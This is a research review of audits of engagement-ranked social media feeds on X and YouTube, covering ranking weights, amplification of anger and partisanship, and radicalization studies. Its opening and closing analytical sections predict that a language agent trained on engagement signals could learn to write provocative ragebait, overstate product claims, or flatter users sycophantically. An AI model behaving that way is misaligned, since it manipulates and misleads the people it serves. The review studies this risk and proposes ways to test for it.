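# What audits of engagement-ranked feeds predict about language agents trained on engagement

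## How feeds are ranked by engagement and how a language model can be trained on the same signals

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X shows a user who opens it. Early feeds showed the newest posts from followed accounts first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, in which a machine-learning model predicts how likely each user is to react to each post, and the posts with the highest predicted reactions appear first. These reactions (clicks, likes, shares, replies, viewing time, return visits) are called engagement signals, and platforms treat them as a measure of success. For about a decade, researchers have run audits, studies that measure what an algorithm shows to whom, to find out whether engagement-based ranking pushes feeds toward outrage and extreme views.

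A ranking algorithm can only choose among existing posts. A language agent, a system that uses a language model to write text in pursuit of a goal and may also publish it, can create new posts, and its developers can train it on the same signals used to rank the feed. Whether the patterns that auditors found in feeds will reappear in the agent's writing depends a good deal on how each system works.

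### A score made of predicted reactions

The best-documented ranking formula comes from Twitter, which became X in July 2023. That March, the company published much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights used in the formula. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a ranking based on ten predicted reactions, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

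On each visit the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model thinned the pool, and a neural network then estimated the probability of each reaction to each remaining post. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the last step as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight that the platform gives it. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the formula, gives further weights of 12.0 for a click through to the author's profile, 75.0 for a reply that the author then engages with, and 0.005 for watching half a video. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are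 the company's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

Two posts with invented probabilities show how much can depend on that judgment. One is a photograph of a rebuilt bridge, which gets many likes but few replies. The other is a remark about the city council that starts arguments.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score at reply weight 13.5 | Score at reply weight 5.0 |
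|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge photograph | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.198 | 0.155 |
| Council remark | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.300 | 0.130 |

The remark ranks first when replies have a weight of 13.5, but the photograph overtakes it when the weight falls below about 6.7, even though neither the posts nor the reader have changed. Li and Gao note that X published a reply weight of 5.0 in August 2026, which would put the photograph first. When they put the new weights for replies and quotes into their simulation of X's ranker, the resulting order correlated with the old one at 0.995, so close calls like the one in the table may be uncommon.

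The meaning of a reply is also debatable. Li and Gao class it as a thoughtful response because the user has to read the post and write an answer. But an angry rebuttal takes the same effort, and audits of real feeds have linked replies to hostile content.

The code that X released in 2025 showed outsiders which reactions the company predicted but not which ones it rewarded. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found a model that predicted 15 reactions, but the code's 30 weights were all set to zero by default, and the values in actual use were missing. X released new code on January 20, 2026, after Elon Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

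The August 2026 release did include weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a JOPR blog post whose author traced the code with AI help, counts about sixty predicted reactions. The weight is still 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. It is 20 for copying a post's link, minus 234 for reporting the post, and 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Social Media Today reported that Business Insider's reading of the same code gave matching figures for replies and copied links.

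A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes comes from dividing their weights, 234 and 0.5. JOPR rejects it because the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions, and a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. A score also doesn't translate directly into reach, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out about the 2023 code in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but their gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that, because reach depends on a loop in which users react and the algorithm responds. The effect of a formula on a feed therefore has to be measured in the feed itself.

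### Amplified compared with what?

The usual measure is amplification, or how much more often a kind of content is seen under a ranking algorithm than under a stated comparison feed. As a ratio:

amplification = share of the content in the ranked feed ÷ share of the content in the comparison feed

A value of 1 means no difference, 1.5 means 50% more, and a value below 1 means the ranking reduces the content's exposure. Many audits instead report a difference in averages, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of the thing measured). Either way, the result depends heavily on the denominator.

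Suppose that 12 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed express out-group animosity, meaning hostility toward a political side other than the reader's or writer's. If a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, has 8 such posts per hundred, then amplification, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.5. If the baseline is instead everything published on the platform, and 16 percent of that is hostile, much of it from accounts that hardly anyone reads, the ratio is 0.75. If the baseline is what users would pick for themselves, and they would choose 6 such posts per hundred, the ratio is 2. Whether the feed amplifies or suppresses hostility therefore depends on the baseline.

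Most audits use the chronological feed as their baseline, including those by Milli and colleagues and by Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. This baseline holds constant whom a person follows, so a preference for angry accounts is not mistaken for an effect of the algorithm. But on X the ranked feed also draws on accounts the user does not follow, so the ratio mixes the choice of sources with the order of posts. Milli and colleagues add that rankings influence whom people follow and what writers produce, and both effects carry over into the chronological feed over time. If writers have learned to post what the algorithm rewards, the comparison will understate the algorithm's long-run influence.

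Comparison with the whole stock of posts has a different weakness, which is that it can confuse the algorithm's effect with differences in follower counts. In Li and Gao's data on the 2024 US election, which include 18,884 posts linking to news sites they had rated for credibility, the average post with a low-credibility link received about a third as many views as the average post with a high-credibility one. Their figures imply that low-credibility posts were about 44 percent of the sample and 20.6 percent of the views, an amplification of about 0.47. This doesn't establish that the algorithm favors credible sources, since mainstream outlets may simply have more followers. In the same paper, a simulated rule that holds a post back unless the model expects enough replies and quotes cuts the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8 percent. Compared with that rule, X's formula amplifies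 low-credibility posts slightly, by a factor of about 1.09.

Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference, which economists infer from what people do, rather than stated preference, which people report when asked. Milli and colleagues measured stated preference by asking 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see posts like each of the top ten in their ranked feed and the ten newest in their chronological one. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones among them lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so on political posts, what users said they wanted differed from what their behavior suggested.

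Ziv Epstein and colleagues found something similar on X, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). They surveyed 715 users about their values and compared each user's two feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them.

Stated preference is not a neutral standard. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten posts each user rated highest, and it contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked feed. But most of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The test was also narrow because it drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement.

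### From reactions to a trained writer

A developer with a record of which texts drew reactions can use it to choose among a language model's drafts without changing the model's parameters. For example, the model writes sixteen versions of a post, a predictor of reactions or a small live audience scores them, and the developer publishes the best. This is feed ranking applied to machine-written candidates. The method can only select from what the model already writes. A style that appears in one draft in a hundred will appear in at least one of sixteen drafts about 15 percent of the time.

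A developer can go further by fine-tuning the model to imitate the posts that earned the most reactions. This changes the model itself, and repeating it compounds the effect. If that one-in-a-hundred style wins four times as often as anything else, and the model copies the winning posts faithfully, the style's share of the output rises to roughly 4, 14, 39 and 72 percent over four rounds, even if nobody asks for it or notices it.

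Reinforcement learning scores new text throughout training instead of relying on a fixed set of winners. The developer first trains a reward model on past reactions or ratings to predict how people will respond to a text. Training then repeats a cycle in which the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because without one, training tends to settle on text that the reward model scores highly but readers do not like.

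A platform could average its score S over an audience and use that average as the reward for training a language model. The weight S gives to replies would then affect what the model writes as well as what the platform shows. The developer could instead train the reward model on stated preference, by asking people which texts they want to see, though that costs more than logging clicks.

### Public posts, adverts and private conversations

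When an agent posts to a public feed, a ranking algorithm determines how many strangers see the post. According to JOPR, X's August 2026 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 when the reader does not follow its author, and cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5 percent of its score. It can also lift a post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place to test how it performs. A new automated account would therefore get some trial exposure, and an operator who spread posts over many accounts would presumably escape much of the penalty for repetition. Because the audience is mixed, an attack on one political side may collect likes from that side's opponents and furious replies from its members, and the formula adds both to the score.

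An agent that writes adverts works under different constraints, because the advertiser pays for the place in the feed and the signal that matters is a click or a purchase rather than an argument in the replies. Hostility is a risk to the brand. JOPR notes that X's code places adverts only beside posts it classes as safe for brands, which suggests that advertisers dislike appearing beside angry posts. Such an agent seems more likely to exaggerate or make false claims about the product than to write hostile adverts.

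A chatbot's only audience is its user, and no ranking algorithm stands between them. Its engagement signals are a thumbs-up, another message or a return visit the next day. The conversation usually includes no political opponent to provoke. Training on these signals seems more likely to produce sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them, including flattery and agreement with false or harmful ideas.

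These differences make it possible to test whether the engagement signal itself favors hostility. If it does, a model trained on public reactions should write more partisan and more hostile posts than it did from the same prompts before training. The untrained model replaces the chronological feed as the baseline in the amplification ratio, which should rise with further training and with a heavier weight on replies. Adverts should shift toward overstated claims, and private chat toward flattery. If what auditors saw came instead from the posts people wrote and the accounts they followed, the shift should be small or absent. The prediction fails if training raises engagement without increasing hostility, overstatement or sycophancy. It would also matter much less if readers, when asked, said they wanted the trained model's text as much as their clicks suggest.

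## Comparisons of real users' feeds with a chronological feed

The largest comparison of ranked and chronological feeds was done inside Twitter. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of its users worldwide on chronological feeds. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

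"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compares how many people with ranked and chronological feeds saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Ranking widened the audience of every major party, in some cases threefold. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart, while in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking multiplied the Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43.

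Yet when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, party made no detectable difference to how much reach each gained. They explain the apparent contradiction by overlap between politicians' audiences. In an invented example, two politicians from the same party each reach 100 users in chronological feeds, 50 of them in common, so the pair reaches 150 people. Ranking then doubles each politician's reach. The pair now reaches 250 people if 150 are in common, but 350 if only 50 are. Part of the right's advantage may therefore come from ranking spreading its posts across a wider range of readers, without favoring any individual right-wing politician.

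In the same data, parties at the political extremes, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in their own countries. The results for news links were less clear. Outlets that the rating service AllSides classes as partisan gained more than those it classes as centrist, but the pattern changed when the researchers used ratings from Ad Fontes Media instead.

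None of these comparisons measured tone. A legislator's party is a poor guide to whether a given post is angry, and a moderate can be as hostile as a radical. The estimates are also probably too low, because users in the control group still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had passed on.

### Anger, partisanship and what readers wanted

Milli and colleagues measured tone directly by asking the people whose feeds they collected. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited, through an online panel, American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading it. At the same moment, the researchers requested the newest posts from the accounts each participant followed.

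Participants then saw the posts from both feeds in random order. For each post they rated the author's anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, and then their own. If a post was political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether the author was attacking one side, and reported how the post made them feel about each side. Because both feeds came from the same person at the same time, differences between people could not explain the result.

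The clearest difference was that authors in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all posts and 0.75 among political posts. Sadness and anxiety rose about half as much as anger across all posts. Partisanship (a post's distance from the political center) and out-group animosity were each 0.24 higher. Participants felt 0.17 worse about the other side after reading posts from the ranked feed, and 0.08 better about their own.

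These results are fairly reliable for a study of this size. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, and the significant results among their 26 outcomes survived a correction for multiple testing. Partisan readers may see hostility where none exists, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the posts, and the pattern was similar. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall.

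Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, by 0.12, but they also felt more anxious, sadder and angrier, with anger rising most, by 0.27. This contradicted one of the five main hypotheses. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms keep the rankings that bring users back and people come back to what makes them feel good. Ranking seems to have selected for strong emotion in general and for anger in particular. A language agent trained on the same reactions might likewise learn to provoke strong emotions, including delight as well as outrage.

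Participants valued the political posts in the engagement-ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. Milli and colleagues also built a feed that ranked posts by what participants said they wanted. This feed was calmer than the engagement-ranked one but had less political variety. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

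Ranking by stated preference may not have to tilt the feed further toward the reader's own side. In the simulation, the researchers gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and broke the many ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of posts without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further toward the reader's side. A reward model trained on stated preference could have the same weakness as the version with random tie-breaking, because readers would approve of text that agreed with them and the model would learn to score agreement highly.

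### Toxic posts, loud accounts and milder news

A French audit from the same months also found more hostility in ranked feeds, but it used a different baseline. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and adverts, and recorded what Twitter displayed on their desktop screens. They compared this with everything published by the accounts the volunteers followed, including posts that a user of a chronological feed might never have scrolled to.

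About 2.2 percent of the published posts were toxic, which the researchers defined as containing insults, threats or obscenities. The share on volunteers' screens was 49 percent higher, or roughly one extra toxic post in every hundred. Across the platform, toxic posts drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, and slightly fewer retweets and quotes. A formula that gives replies a high weight would probably favor toxic posts.

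But Bouchaud and colleagues found that exposure peaked for posts with a fairly high rate of replies per view and then collapsed. Posts with a reply rate above 1.67 percent appeared 97 percent less often than expected from the number of such posts. The researchers suggest that Twitter stops recommending popular posts to make room for fresh ones. The pattern could also arise partly because they calculated reply rates weeks after the posts were published. By then, a post that Twitter had shown only to its author's most devoted followers would have few views but many replies per view, so low exposure would have caused the high reply rate.

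Several other patterns in the French data concern whose posts the feed showed. Posts from accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as expected from their number, and posts from accounts that rarely published were overrepresented even more. Posts from the small part of a volunteer's network that belonged to the same tightly connected community also appeared twice as often as expected. Some of this probably reflects rules that Twitter added to keep feeds varied. A language model trained on reactions has no such rules unless its developer adds them, so these patterns are unlikely to reappear in its writing.

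The political results were less consistent. Ranking favored like-minded accounts for volunteers on the left, but it showed center-right volunteers 24 percent fewer like-minded accounts and 88 percent more accounts further to the right. Only 33 volunteers were on the center-right, too few to support much of a conclusion.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the American data that Milli and colleagues had collected to examine which accounts gained from ranking. Since the sample leaned left, they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter less than four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost most. Right-leaning accounts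 gained among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Efstratiou and colleagues then asked whether politics explained the gain. They had a language model mark each post as agitating if it stirred up controversy or conflict, and fitted a regression to 2,667 accounts. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, and so did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Accounts that posted more about politics or shared more links lost visibility. After the regression controlled for these factors, leaning right no longer predicted any gain, although leaning left still predicted a loss. On average, 30 percent of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22 percent for a left-leaning account and 12 percent for a neutral one.

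This suggests that ranking rewarded a style that was more common on the right, which may also bear on what Huszár and colleagues found in 2020. But it is still a correlation, and Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the algorithm was already promoting them. The agitation labels were only moderately accurate when checked against 200 posts that one researcher had labeled by hand. The reanalysis also provides a small test of the score boost that Twitter's 2023 code gave paying subscribers, whose accounts gained no more visibility than unverified ones.

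*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that X's ranked feed contained less news than its chronological feed, but that the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources, which agreed less with the user's politics. The researchers had expected less news, but they had also predicted that its sources would be more extreme, less reliable and closer to the user's politics. They followed 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. A browser extension recorded the posts in each user's usual feed for the first week, then locked the user into the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order.

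The ranked feed could still have shown more anger. Wang and colleagues rated the news outlets that posts linked to, so their measure left out angry posts without links, and Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that post many links lost visibility. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which can make it less partisan than a feed of only the accounts the user chose. In the February 2023 data, too, the chronological feeds divided more sharply along party lines than the ranked ones.

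In these audits, the evidence that ranking favors a hostile tone is stronger than the evidence that it favors extreme positions. If users' reactions themselves cause this pattern, training a language model on them should make its tone more hostile before it makes its positions more extreme.

### How an angry reply comes to count as approval

Milli and colleagues asked people about particular posts, while Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about the values people hold in general. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how they prioritized 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, drawn from a standard psychological theory. A browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed,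 which X ranks, along with posts from the accounts the participant followed.

A language model trained on human judgments identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the ranked feed. They used a rank correlation to compare each participant's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which X amplified them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly reversed.

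Posts from the accounts participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values that X amplified correlated negatively with participants' values, at −0.15. X tended to promote posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring and dependability. The researchers repeated the comparison for participants' own reactions in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds.

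| Correlation with participants' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified, main study | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified, replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies did not, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with theirs. Stanford HAI's summary, that users engage more with content they disagree with, is therefore too broad.

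Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. When a user sees an infuriating post and writes a rebuttal, the platform records a reply, and the prediction model learns that this user tends to reply to posts of that kind. The model then predicts a higher chance of a reply to the next such post. The formula multiplies that chance by a large weight, so the post rises in the feed and gives the user more to rebut. The anger in the reply never counts against the post. The user could mute the author or mark the post as unwanted, but may not want to end the argument.

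Replies made up only 6.8 percent of recorded interactions, but a rough calculation shows how they could still contribute most of the ranking score. It assumes that the model's predictions match these frequencies and that every other interaction is a like. At the weights Twitter published in 2023, 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points for every 100 interactions, and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6. Replies would then supply two-thirds of the total, or half if the other interactions were all reposts, which had a weight of 1.0. At the reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026, their share would be between 27 and 42 percent. The real score has many more terms, and X may have used other weights in autumn 2024.

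The evidence that users' replies drove their feeds is weak. The analysis of personal reactions drew on 961 interactions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those interactions (6.8 percent) were replies. The replies also came after the extension had collected the feeds, so they are only a proxy for the same people's earlier behavior. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data.

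The gap between the parties may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers appear to have estimated one amplification figure for each value across all participants. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone, the correlation would be lower for Democrats, who tend to rank those values lower, even if the algorithm learned nothing from their replies. The paper reports that engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X might carry more right-wing content, or that the parties might react differently to posts they dislike, but declined to choose between the two.

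The reply mechanism, if it is real, is more likely than the other patterns in these audits to carry over to a language model trained on engagement. Reply counts don't record whether a reply agrees with a post or rebuts it, so a reward model trained on them would also treat rebuttals as successes. Unlike a ranker, which can only promote existing posts, a language model could write provocative ones.

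thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, proposes having a language model read each reply and judge whether its author is glad or sorry that the post exists. Replies of the second kind would then lower the post's score, or at least raise it much less. The same correction could be applied to a reward model, though it would favor posts that please their readers and could encourage flattery.

### The change to X's reply predictor

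On August 18, 2026, as press coverage of the study spread, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the account of replies but said the algorithm no longer worked this way. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier wrote that the reply predictor, the part of the model that estimates the chance of a reply, had been the largest source of ragebait (posts meant to provoke angry reactions). Bier said the company had known that angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, the company gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" in July, and ragebait fell about tenfold.

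The change in the published code appears smaller than "15x" suggests. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a review of the August release by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, lists a reply weight of 5, plus 15 when the two users follow each other. The total of 20 is four times the ordinary weight. An agency's blog is a weak source, but other readings of the same code also give a base weight of 5.

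Under this rule, X still rewards a stranger's provocation for the replies it is likely to draw, but friends' posts rank above it. So even if ragebait did fall tenfold, we couldn't tell how much of the problem came from misreading angry replies and how much from filling feeds with strangers. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Bier said when he announced the change in July that the algorithm had lacked data on who followed whom, which made the replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

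Bier's statement is testimony from an insider with access to data that no outside researcher has seen. The admission that X's own predictor was spreading ragebait deserves some weight because it reflects badly on the company. Bier had overseen the change credited with the tenfold improvement, so that claim deserves less weight. Bier did not define ragebait or give a measurement period or comparison group, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

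Informal reports from users leave the size of the effect uncertain. thezvi found that followed accounts supplied 27 percent of one personal feed in April 2026 and 37 percent in July, after the change. If ragebait came only from accounts the user didn't follow and made up a constant share of those accounts' posts, that shift would have reduced it by about 14 percent. Other users said their feeds had suddenly filled with people they knew, so the effect may have varied widely.

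The growing share of strangers' posts also limits how far some of these audits apply. Epstein and colleagues compared only posts from accounts that users followed, as did Bouchaud and colleagues in their amplification figures. In the French sample, about 37 percent of the feed came from accounts that users didn't follow. By early 2026, in informal counts by four users, the share was between 73 and 95 percent. Strangers' posts may differ in relevant ways from those of followed accounts. In the French sample, far-right posts were about two to four times as common among strangers' posts as among posts from accounts the volunteers followed.

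### Effects on readers and writers

Comparing two feeds shows what a platform put in front of people, but does not by itself show how it affected them. Milli and colleagues recorded how participants felt about the other political side immediately after reading a single post. That feeling might fade within an hour or build up over years. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months had found no significant effect of ranking on affective polarization, the gap in warmth between people's own political side and the other. Wang and colleagues, who did control which feed people used, found that a week in each changed users' behavior but had little effect on their overall view of the platform.

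Measuring lasting effects takes longer experiments that either assign feeds at random or test new ranking rules. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week randomized trial on X. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) tests new ranking rules.

We can learn even less about writers from these comparisons, because they treat the supply of posts as fixed. Efstratiou and colleagues found that agitating accounts gained visibility in February 2023, but two weeks of data aren't enough to tell whether those accounts had become more agitating because it brought them more attention or had always written that way. Even Twitter's control group could not settle this, because its members had chronological feeds but read posts by people who were writing for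 an audience that mostly had ranked ones.

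## Automated test accounts, browsing records and the dispute over YouTube radicalization

X lets the same user see a ranked feed and a chronological one. That comparison is less useful on YouTube, where viewers choose the next video from a homepage or a sidebar of suggestions, or let the next suggestion play automatically. The company says recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube held people's attention by suggesting increasingly extreme videos, and that it "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

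For YouTube's recommendations to radicalize people, YouTube has to suggest extreme videos to people who are watching milder ones, and those people have to watch the suggested videos and not have found them otherwise. Studies that tested only one of these conditions have often seemed to contradict each other. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and said that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by half. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old version, so later audits cannot settle what happened before the change.

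### Commenters who moved and links that led nowhere much

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known early evidence for a path to extremism. It sorts political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "alt-right" promoted them openly.

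The researchers could not see what people watched, so they tracked who commented, using more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. Of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40 percent had in some earlier year commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Commenters on mainstream media channels never made up more than 6 percent. About 12 percent of those who commented only on the milder communities' videos in 2017 commented on an alt-right video in 2018, most of them once or twice.

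So people did move, but we can't tell from their comments why, and some may have come to argue. To test the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over 2 million suggestions between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on them at random. Starting from the alt-lite, the viewer reached an alt-right channel in five clicks about 4 percent of the time through suggested channels and about 0.05 percent of the time through suggested videos. The video figure is probably too high, because that simulation ignored suggestions leading to channels outside the sample, which made up at least three-quarters of the total.

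In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion, that YouTube steered viewers away from extremist channels and toward mainstream ones. They based this on estimates of how often YouTube displayed each recommendation. Critics objected that they had simulated viewers who were not logged in. YouTube tailors its recommendations to what a person has watched, and these simulated viewers had no watch history.

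The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which also left out personalization. The two studies may not disagree much about the facts. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 5 percent of the paths in Horta Ribeiro's study led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16 percent in the study that cleared YouTube. Some paths toward extreme channels can exist even when most of the traffic runs the other way.

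### Training a fake viewer

A sock puppet, an automated account that researchers control, can supply the missing history. The audit usually has a training phase, in which the account watches videos of a chosen kind, and a test phase, in which the researchers record what the platform suggests. They can give two accounts histories that differ in only one feature, which is impossible with real people. But the result can depend on the researchers' choices about whether the account logs in, how many videos it watches and for how long, and which suggestions it follows.

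Haroon and colleagues ran the largest audit of this kind on YouTube, with more than 100,000 automated test accounts. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from left to right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions from a fixed starting video. The recommendations matched the politics of the training videos and became more radical as the researchers followed the suggestions, especially for accounts trained on right-leaning videos.

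"Radical" has a particular meaning here. To place a video, the researchers found the Twitter users who had posted it and counted the well-known liberals (L) and conservatives (C) whom those users followed:

slant = (C − L) ÷ (C + L)

The score runs from −1 to +1 and measures how one-sided a video's audience is. An ordinary campaign speech that only loyal partisans share could score close to a white nationalist video. The accounts' behavior was also unusual, since few people watch 100 political videos from one side in a row and then accept whatever comes next. The accounts were not logged in, because creating so many Google accounts was impractical. YouTube can still personalize through cookies, but a later team that tested both logged-in and logged-out accounts found that the match between suggestions and viewing history differed between the two.

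*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), a smaller audit that used a separate Google account for each of its 360 bots, reported the opposite result. The two audits used such different accounts and ways of scoring videos that neither result refutes the other, but neither is a safe basis for saying which side YouTube favors.

### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, when concern about radicalization was greatest. Far-right videos rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent of viewing time, while the number of people whose news viewing was mostly far-right fell slightly after 2016. Viewing did not become more extreme as a session went on, which would be expected if recommendations were pulling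 people toward extremes. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web, which suggests they already had this preference when they came to YouTube.

The browsing records showed what people clicked but not what YouTube had offered them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed between July and December 2020. They used published lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative list is broad, and its most prominent channel is Joe Rogan's.

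Fifteen percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Subscribers to at least one such channel made up 85 percent of the views of extremist videos and 93 percent of the views of alternative ones. About half of the views of each kind came through links from outside YouTube, but so did 42 percent of the views of mainstream news videos.

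Chen and colleagues also gave the "rabbit hole" a definition strict enough to count, by adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
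| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in ten thousand is very few, but 3 percent of users would be many people on a site as large as YouTube. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound.

Earlier attitudes predicted viewing far better. In 2018, two years before the extension recorded their browsing, participants had answered questions measuring hostility to women. In the researchers' model, someone with the lowest hostility score would spend 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels, while someone with the highest score would spend 383. But when participants were already watching an extremist video, 41 percent of the suggestions beside it led to other extremist channels.

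That last figure helps explain why reviews of this research sound more alarming than the browsing studies. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, found 23 relevant studies, of which 14 implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. But they counted a study as implicating the recommender whether the recommender led people from harmless videos to problematic ones or suggested more problematic videos to people already watching one. An early report by Chen and colleagues is among the 14, even though 90 percent of the views of extremist videos in it came from people with high racial resentment. Only four of the 23 studies took personalization into account, and the topics ranged from vaccines to videos unsuitable for children.

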